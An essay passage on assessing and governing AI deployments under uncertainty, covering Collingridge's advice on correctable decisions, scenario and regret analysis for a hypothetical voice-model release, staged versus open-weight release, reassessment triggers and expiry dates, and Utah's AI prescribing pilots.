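| Uses of a new research method | What it makes cheaper or easier | No reliable range for anything further |

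An employment office or a hospital can test one use of an AI system on its own records, though it can't test for effects that the records don't contain. This ability strengthens the case for assessment by deployers more than the case for assessment by anyone else.

Developers can predict how their system will perform in tests and can list many kinds of misuse. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can know its model well without knowing how strangers will use it. A developer's confident forecast about jobs or elections deserves little extra trust just because the developer built the model.

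Outside assessors are no better than developers at predicting distant effects, but they can check whether a prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. A licensing authority could reasonably require a trial like the Swedish one for medical software. If it required the same of general-purpose models, it would have to refuse them all or accept guesses.

Funders and conferences have to look furthest ahead, so their predictions are the weakest. They can still ask what a method makes easier to do, which needs little foresight. They have much less reason to reject work over a long chain of possible consequences.

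Thierer and others who favor releasing first are right that some effects become visible only in use. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. But supporters of releasing first go too far if they treat all prediction as speculation, because environmental assessors missed few effects completely and OpenAI named the main kinds of misuse before they were common.

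## How an assessment stays useful when the technology changes direction

An assessor whose predictions may be out of date within months can try to forecast better, or look for decisions that do little damage if the forecast is wrong. David Collingridge thought forecasting the effects of a young technology was hopeless, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct, in the definition Croy quotes, if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and put right at little expense.

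Genus and Stirling collect Collingridge's more practical advice. Many small units are better than a few large ones, because people can change or abandon them one at a time. If nobody knows what it would cost to undo a decision, the option with low fixed costs is safer because a mistake wastes less money. Warning signs include long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A hospital follows this advice if it rents cancer software by the month and keeps its radiologists in practice, but not if it signs a ten-year contract for the same software and dismisses half its radiologists.

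Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy objects that he gave no way to decide how much of it is worth paying for. Monitoring and easy withdrawal are worth the money only if the mistakes they catch are likely to be serious, and judging that requires some ability to predict. In 1908, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust. Speed also sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy therefore defends a weaker rule, that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

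This objection seems right, but the forecast that an assessor needs can be very rough.

### Three ways to plan without a single forecast

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments can't depend on one forecast of AI progress through 2030. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that relying on a single forecast leads either to inaction, because the parties can't agree on it, or to overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

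Planners in fields such as water management have developed methods for planning when conditions may change unexpectedly. An AI company might face the same problem with a voice model that can hold a convincing telephone conversation. Small firms could use it to answer customers, and criminals could use it to impersonate relatives or bank staff.

In scenario analysis, the company's planners would write a few contrasting stories about the future and test each option against all of them. They would start by listing the factors that could affect the outcome, then pick the two or three that matter most and are hardest to predict. For the voice model, these might be how fast criminals take it up and how fast banks tighten their checks. Each could be fast or slow, which gives four futures. The planners would describe each future in enough detail to notice contradictions, then list the early signs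 that it is coming. A small firm could do this in a day or two. But a team that never thought of romance scams would leave them out of all four stories.

Robust decision making uses a computer model to test each option in hundreds of plausible futures. It typically goes like this:

1. The planners list their options, the quantities they are unsure about and the results they would count as failure.
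2. The computer combines different values of the uncertain quantities. Ten values for each of three quantities give 1,000 futures. It then calculates how each option turns out in every one.
3. The planners look for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the option to deal with that weakness and run the model again.
5. They show the decision-makers what each remaining option gives up in exchange for safety.

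Suppose a gradual launch leads to unacceptable fraud in 150 of the 1,000 futures, and in 140 of those, criminals adopt the model within a month while banks take more than a year to respond. The company now knows to brief the banks before the launch. It can't conclude that the chance of failure is 15%, because nobody knows how likely each of the 1,000 futures is.

Planners use adaptive pathways for decisions they can take in steps. For each measure, they ask under what conditions it would stop working and what they could still switch to at that point. They draw the possible sequences, often like a metro map, and choose a first step that leaves several good options open. Then they decide what to monitor and at what value to switch. The voice company could start with 1,000 business customers, add identity checks if fraud rises, and withdraw the model if the checks fail. If it published the model's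 weights, it could not take them back and switch to another path.

The threshold for switching has to allow for the time switching takes. Suppose the company can tolerate 400 fraud cases a month, but cases double every month and identity checks take two months to introduce. It has to start introducing the checks at 100 cases a month. If it waited until 400, it would have 1,600 a month by the time the checks were in place.

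### A release decision

Suppose the voice company can release its model to everyone, release it in stages or wait. In a benign future, hardly anyone misuses the model. In a mixed future, fraud rises but banks adapt. In a bad future, fraud grows faster than anyone can respond. The table gives an invented value for each outcome, which combines the benefits and harms to everyone.

| Option | Benign future | Mixed future | Bad future | Largest regret |
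|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 40 | −200 | 200 |
| Staged release | 70 | 45 | −30 | 30 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. Staged release has a regret of 30 in the benign future, because full release would have yielded 100 instead of 70. It has no regret in the mixed future, where it is the best option. In the bad future its regret is 30, because waiting would have avoided the loss. Its largest regret is 30, much lower than the largest regret of any other option. A company that wants to limit its largest regret can choose staged release without estimating how likely each future is.

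A company that wants the best average result needs only rough probabilities. If the bad future has probability p and the other two are equally likely, full release yields 70 × (1 − p) − 200p on average, where 70 is the midpoint of 100 and 40. Staged release yields 57.5 × (1 − p) − 30p, and waiting yields 0. Staged release is therefore best whenever p is between about 7% and 66%, so an expert who puts the chance of the bad future at 10% and one who puts it at 60% should both recommend it.

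Staged release is best when p is between 15% and 60%, whether or not the company splits the remaining probability evenly between the benign and mixed futures.

The payoffs matter more, and they depend on several assumptions, including that a shopkeeper's saved time and a pensioner's stolen savings can be measured on the same scale. A reader who counts the losses in the bad future double would get a range of about 4% to 49%, which still covers most of what experts might plausibly believe.

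Valuing waiting at zero assumes that no rival is about to launch a similar model, since a launch would change the baseline. It also assumes that the company learns nothing while it waits. If the company used the time to develop a way of detecting artificial voices, waiting would be worth more.

Above all, the −30 assumes that the company notices the bad future during the first stage and then pulls back. If it misses the signs half the time and goes on to a full release, the average result in the bad future falls to −115. Staged release is then best only between about 13% and 33%. If the company misses the signs four times in five, staged release is never the best option. A developer that announces a staged release but hardly monitors it therefore takes nearly the same risk as one that releases everything at once.

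### When the company can't take the model back

Now suppose the company publishes the model's weights, first to a few hundred researchers and then to everyone. If the bad future arrives during the first stage, the company can cancel the second, but copies are already circulating. Staged release therefore yields −180 in the bad future instead of −30.

With the even split, staged release now beats full release only if p is above 38%, but waiting beats staged release as soon as p is above 24%. Staged release is therefore never the best option on average. The company should publish the weights to everyone if p is below about 26% and wait if it is higher. The experts who said 10% and 60% now give opposite advice, so the company needs the kind of forecast that it could do without before. (If the mixed future were much more likely than the benign one, staged release could still win narrowly.)

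A release can also become irreversible by accident. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first ran its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a model also has to protect its weights.

A release is much easier to correct if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can track users and revoke their access. But Solaiman points out that this arrangement limits outside research and leaves more power with a few large companies, which are the kind of drawbacks Collingridge warned about. The payoffs in the example would have to include these drawbacks, and people who worry about concentrated power would probably give them much more weight than a developer would.

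OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 falls between the reversible and the irreversible case. Solaiman describes how the company published the model in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while studying the effects with outside partners. OpenAI couldn't recall a version once people had downloaded it, but it could hold back the next one. How people used a small version also gave the company some idea of how they might use a larger one.

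This way of staging makes more sense for published weights than giving the same model to more and more people, because each step adds only a little to the public's risk. But if spammers ignore a model until its text is good enough to fool people, the weaker versions will look harmless right up to the last step. There is also no standard length for a stage. Solaiman thinks substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

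### What to write down so that others can revise it

An assessment is much easier to revise if its writers plan for that from the start. The voice company might include the following:

| Part of the assessment | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Recorded assumption | Most banks will call customers back before acting on an urgent request by phone |
| Monitoring after release | Banks report confirmed cases of voice fraud every month |
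| Reassessment trigger | 100 confirmed cases in one month |
| Expiry date | Access ends after 12 months unless the company renews the assessment |
| Authority to withdraw | The head of safety can suspend access within a day, without asking the sales department |

A recorded assumption should be specific enough for someone to find out that it is wrong. The company can check the assumption about banks by phoning 50 branches, but nothing it observes in a particular month could show that "society will adapt" is false.

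A reassessment trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that requires the assessor to reopen the assessment. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act leaves deployers to judge when their assessment is out of date, and a trigger reduces that discretion. It also settles what level of harm is too high before the time when a company has most to lose by admitting that harm has reached that level.

Mengesha notes that triggers that go off falsely damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while triggers that fail to go off let harm build up unseen. If the company checks ten triggers every month and each has a 2% chance of going off for no reason, it can expect two or three false alarms a year. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a day's investigation, but probably not if it shuts the product down.

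Frontier developers already use triggers, but most are based on what their models can do in tests. Mengesha wants some to be based on effects outside the company, and wants other organisations to know in advance how a developer will respond. The proposal is a public registry of scenarios, where developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to a given scenario. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. For the voice model, a bank could see from the registry that the company planned to add identity checks at 100 cases and that nobody planned to warn customers. Companies have reason to resist the registry because it would limit their freedom to improvise.

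Under a scheduled review, delay favours the company because the system stays in use even if nobody reviews it. An expiry date removes that advantage, since permission lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. It also catches problems for which nobody thought of a trigger.

All of this depends on information about what happens after release, which is often missing. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* says that most of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from occasional investigative journalism. It praises Anthropic for sharing anonymised data on how people use its assistant at work, but calls such disclosure the exception. Governments need this kind of information too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent governance frameworks already contain ways to adapt, but warns that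 these work only with up-to-date information about the systems.

Finally, somebody must be able to act on what the monitoring shows. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, another 2025 article, would apply this to regulation by letting institutions revise rules as they see what happens. That would help when rules become outdated, but companies would find it harder to plan, and regulators could loosen rules as easily as tighten them.

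### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah combines most of these parts. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began to let an AI prescribe acne creams to adults without an office visit. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

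1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a different account in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, with two physicians approving every prescription at first, then weekly reviews, and finally monthly samples of at least 10% of cases. In both accounts, human checks become lighter as evidence accumulates, but a patient might reasonably want to know which schedule applies.

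The state also sets conditions for moving on. Physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI must never have missed a case it should have refused or passed to a human. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company has to report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to checking every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end a pilot at any time, for any reason. A pilot expires after 12 months, but the office can grant up to two one-year extensions.

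Collingridge would probably have approved of the choice of product too, because a wrong acne cream usually causes a rash that clears up when the patient stops using it. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or harm that is harder to undo, and it has so far excluded controlled substances and emergency care.

The stages catch common errors well but often miss rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction that a physician would have prevented, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. This is why the later samples matter, and why it matters that patients can easily report problems.

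Agreement with physicians is also a limited measure. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company hopes the app will free dermatologists to see patients at risk of skin cancer. A high agreement rate wouldn't show whether that happens, or whether people who skip the office visit miss the chance for a doctor to notice a suspicious mole. To find out, the state would need to compare how long patients with suspicious moles waited before the pilot began with how long they wait a year later.

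Utah also cannot waive federal law. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, a law professor asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA approval.

### Who uses the power to withdraw

An earlier Utah pilot shows how such a power works. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state kept the right to change or cancel the pilot, but the board can only advise.

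The refusal was defensible, because the first stage exists to expose problems while a human can still catch them. The state also tightened the rules at some point. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state has also removed two drugs from the list. The new threshold is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills show little about how the AI handles antidepressants. The state hasn't said whether the board's letter prompted these changes.

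But the office that can end a pilot also selected it, and fostering innovation is one of its three official objectives. A cancelled pilot may look like the office's failure, so the office has some reason for wishful thinking, as a developer does. Giving the medical board the power to suspend a pilot for 30 days would reduce this problem. The board has its own bias, since physicians may lose work to the AI, but a short suspension would do limited damage if the board was wrong.

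Each agreement is public, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish a quarterly report that includes the current stage and the dates of earlier changes (*Regulatory Relief Process*). This makes it harder for a company to move to lighter checks unnoticed.

### The precautionary principle

Some people prefer to avoid such experiments and wait until a system's safety is clear. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environmental conference in 1992, contains the weak version. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The strong version, which Thierer rejects, requires a developer to prove a system safe before releasing it.

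Hardly anyone objects to the weak version, partly because it doesn't specify how serious a threat must be, how much evidence of it is needed, or which measures count as cost-effective. In the voice example, a supporter could use it to defend either staging or waiting.

The strong version of the precautionary principle is clearer but has worse problems. Waiting also causes harm, as when patients go without a better diagnosis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because every option, including regulation, carries some risk. In practice, people apply it only to the risks they have noticed, which are usually those of the new technology rather than those of carrying on as before.

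The rule also ignores how likely the harm is. In the voice example, waiting has the best worst case because it yields 0, while the other options can lose 30 or 200. This is true even if the chance of the bad future is only one in 1,000, when full release would be worth about 70 on average. A rule that gives up that much to avoid such a small risk would have blocked most useful inventions.

The principle is most convincing when harm is irreversible. A company that has published its model's weights may learn as much from the first stage of release as one that can still withdraw its model, but it can't use what it learns to reverse the decision. Waiting keeps the choice open, which has some value even to a company that thinks the bad future is unlikely. In the example with published weights, waiting also has the lowest maximum regret, at 100 compared with 180 for staged release and 200 for full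 release. Even then, waiting is worthwhile only if the company expects to learn something in the meantime, because otherwise it would face the same decision later with no more information.

### Harms that build up slowly

Triggers work well for fraud, which produces victims and police reports, but badly for harms without a clear starting point. Mengesha gives the example of psychological harm that emerges gradually in vulnerable groups who use frontier models for a long time, and finds no triggers for it in current safety policies.

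Part of the problem is how assessors define the trigger for reopening an assessment. Suppose radiologists who work with cancer software gradually lose their skill at reading scans unaided. They find 80% of tumours at first, and the figure drops by half a percentage point a month. If the hospital reopens its assessment only when the figure drops by three points in a single month, it will never reopen it, even though its radiologists find only 62% of tumours after three years. If it instead compares each result with the level before release and acts on a drop of five points, it will notice the decline after ten months. To do this, it has to measure the radiologists' unaided skill before the software arrives, which is easy at that point but impossible later.

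Even when a measurement changes, the cause may be unclear. If translators' earnings fall for three years, the reason could be AI, a recession or a change in what publishers buy. Staged release can help if the order is random. Suppose an employment agency chooses ten of twenty similar towns by lot, introduces a ranking tool there, and introduces it in the other ten a year later. If long-term unemployment rises more in the first ten during that year, the tool becomes a likely explanation. This works for tools that an organisation introduces town by town, but not for a chatbot that becomes available to everyone on the same day.

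Measurements chosen beforehand will miss some slow harms, because nobody thought to measure them. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted monitoring and public debate to continue after a technology is established. An assessor could spend one day a year asking users, former users and people who work alongside the system what has changed for them. Their answers would be hard to score, but they might reveal early signs of something to measure the following year.

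### When people come to depend on the system

The ability to withdraw a system becomes less valuable as people come to rely on the system. Collingridge called this entrenchment. In the voice example, staged release loses only 30 in the bad future because the company stops early. Three years later, doctors' surgeries and emergency helplines might use the model to answer calls and have no staff left to take over. Switching it off could then mean losing 150 in services on top of the losses from fraud. The release would have gone, without anyone deciding it should, from easy to reverse to almost as irreversible as published weights.

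Genus and Stirling add that competition can make entrenchment worse, because companies concentrate on improving the dominant technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts with a stake in that technology may also dismiss criticism.

Organisations can slow the growth of their dependence on a system while it is still new. A hospital could have its radiologists read one scan in ten without AI. If the software saves 44% of their reading time, as in the Swedish screening trial, the saving would fall to about 40%, which seems a small loss if it means they can keep working when the software fails. A surgery could keep a second supplier and switch off its voice model for one afternoon a year to see what stops working. An assessor could also make dependence a trigger for reopening the assessment, for example when more than half of a region's helplines use the same model.

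Few organisations will pay for spare staff unprompted, because each saves money by cutting them and expects others to help in an emergency. A government that buys AI for public services could require a fallback in its contracts. It would pay more for those services in ordinary years, and voters might see the extra spending as waste.

A company can also withdraw a system partially, by blocking one use, lowering the number of calls per customer or returning to an older version. Utah's rule that physicians resume checking every prescription keeps the service available while it is under suspicion, as long as enough physicians are free to do the checking.

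### When updates come faster than assessments

A developer that updates its model every two weeks makes 26 updates a year. If each update needed a six-week assessment, a year's assessments would take 156 weeks of work, enough to occupy three teams full-time. The developer would either stop improving the product, including its safety, or stop taking the assessments seriously.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's approved proposal. This rule is practical for one company that treats one condition with creams from a short list, but it would overwhelm an office that had to approve changes to a general-purpose model.

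A more workable approach is to assess a range of changes in advance. The developer describes which kinds of update it expects to make, how it will test them and which results would put an update outside the range. Updates within the range need only automatic tests. The FDA already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Over a year in the example, the developer might run the tests 26 times, spend a week on each of four updates that add new abilities or users, and do one full assessment. That comes to about ten weeks of work instead of 156.

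Many small changes can add up to a large one. If a developer updates a model 26 times in a year and each update lowers accuracy for one group of users by 0.3 percentage points, each drop might be dismissed as trivial, but accuracy for that group will have fallen by almost eight points by the end of the year. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it assessed in full, and keep a working copy of that version so it can go back to it.

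Tests can't show when people start using an unchanged model for something new. If the voice company's customers begin using its model for conversations with lonely parents, the model will affect different people, and the company may need to reopen its assessment even though its engineers have changed nothing. Monitoring how people use the model would reveal such a shift sooner than testing each update.
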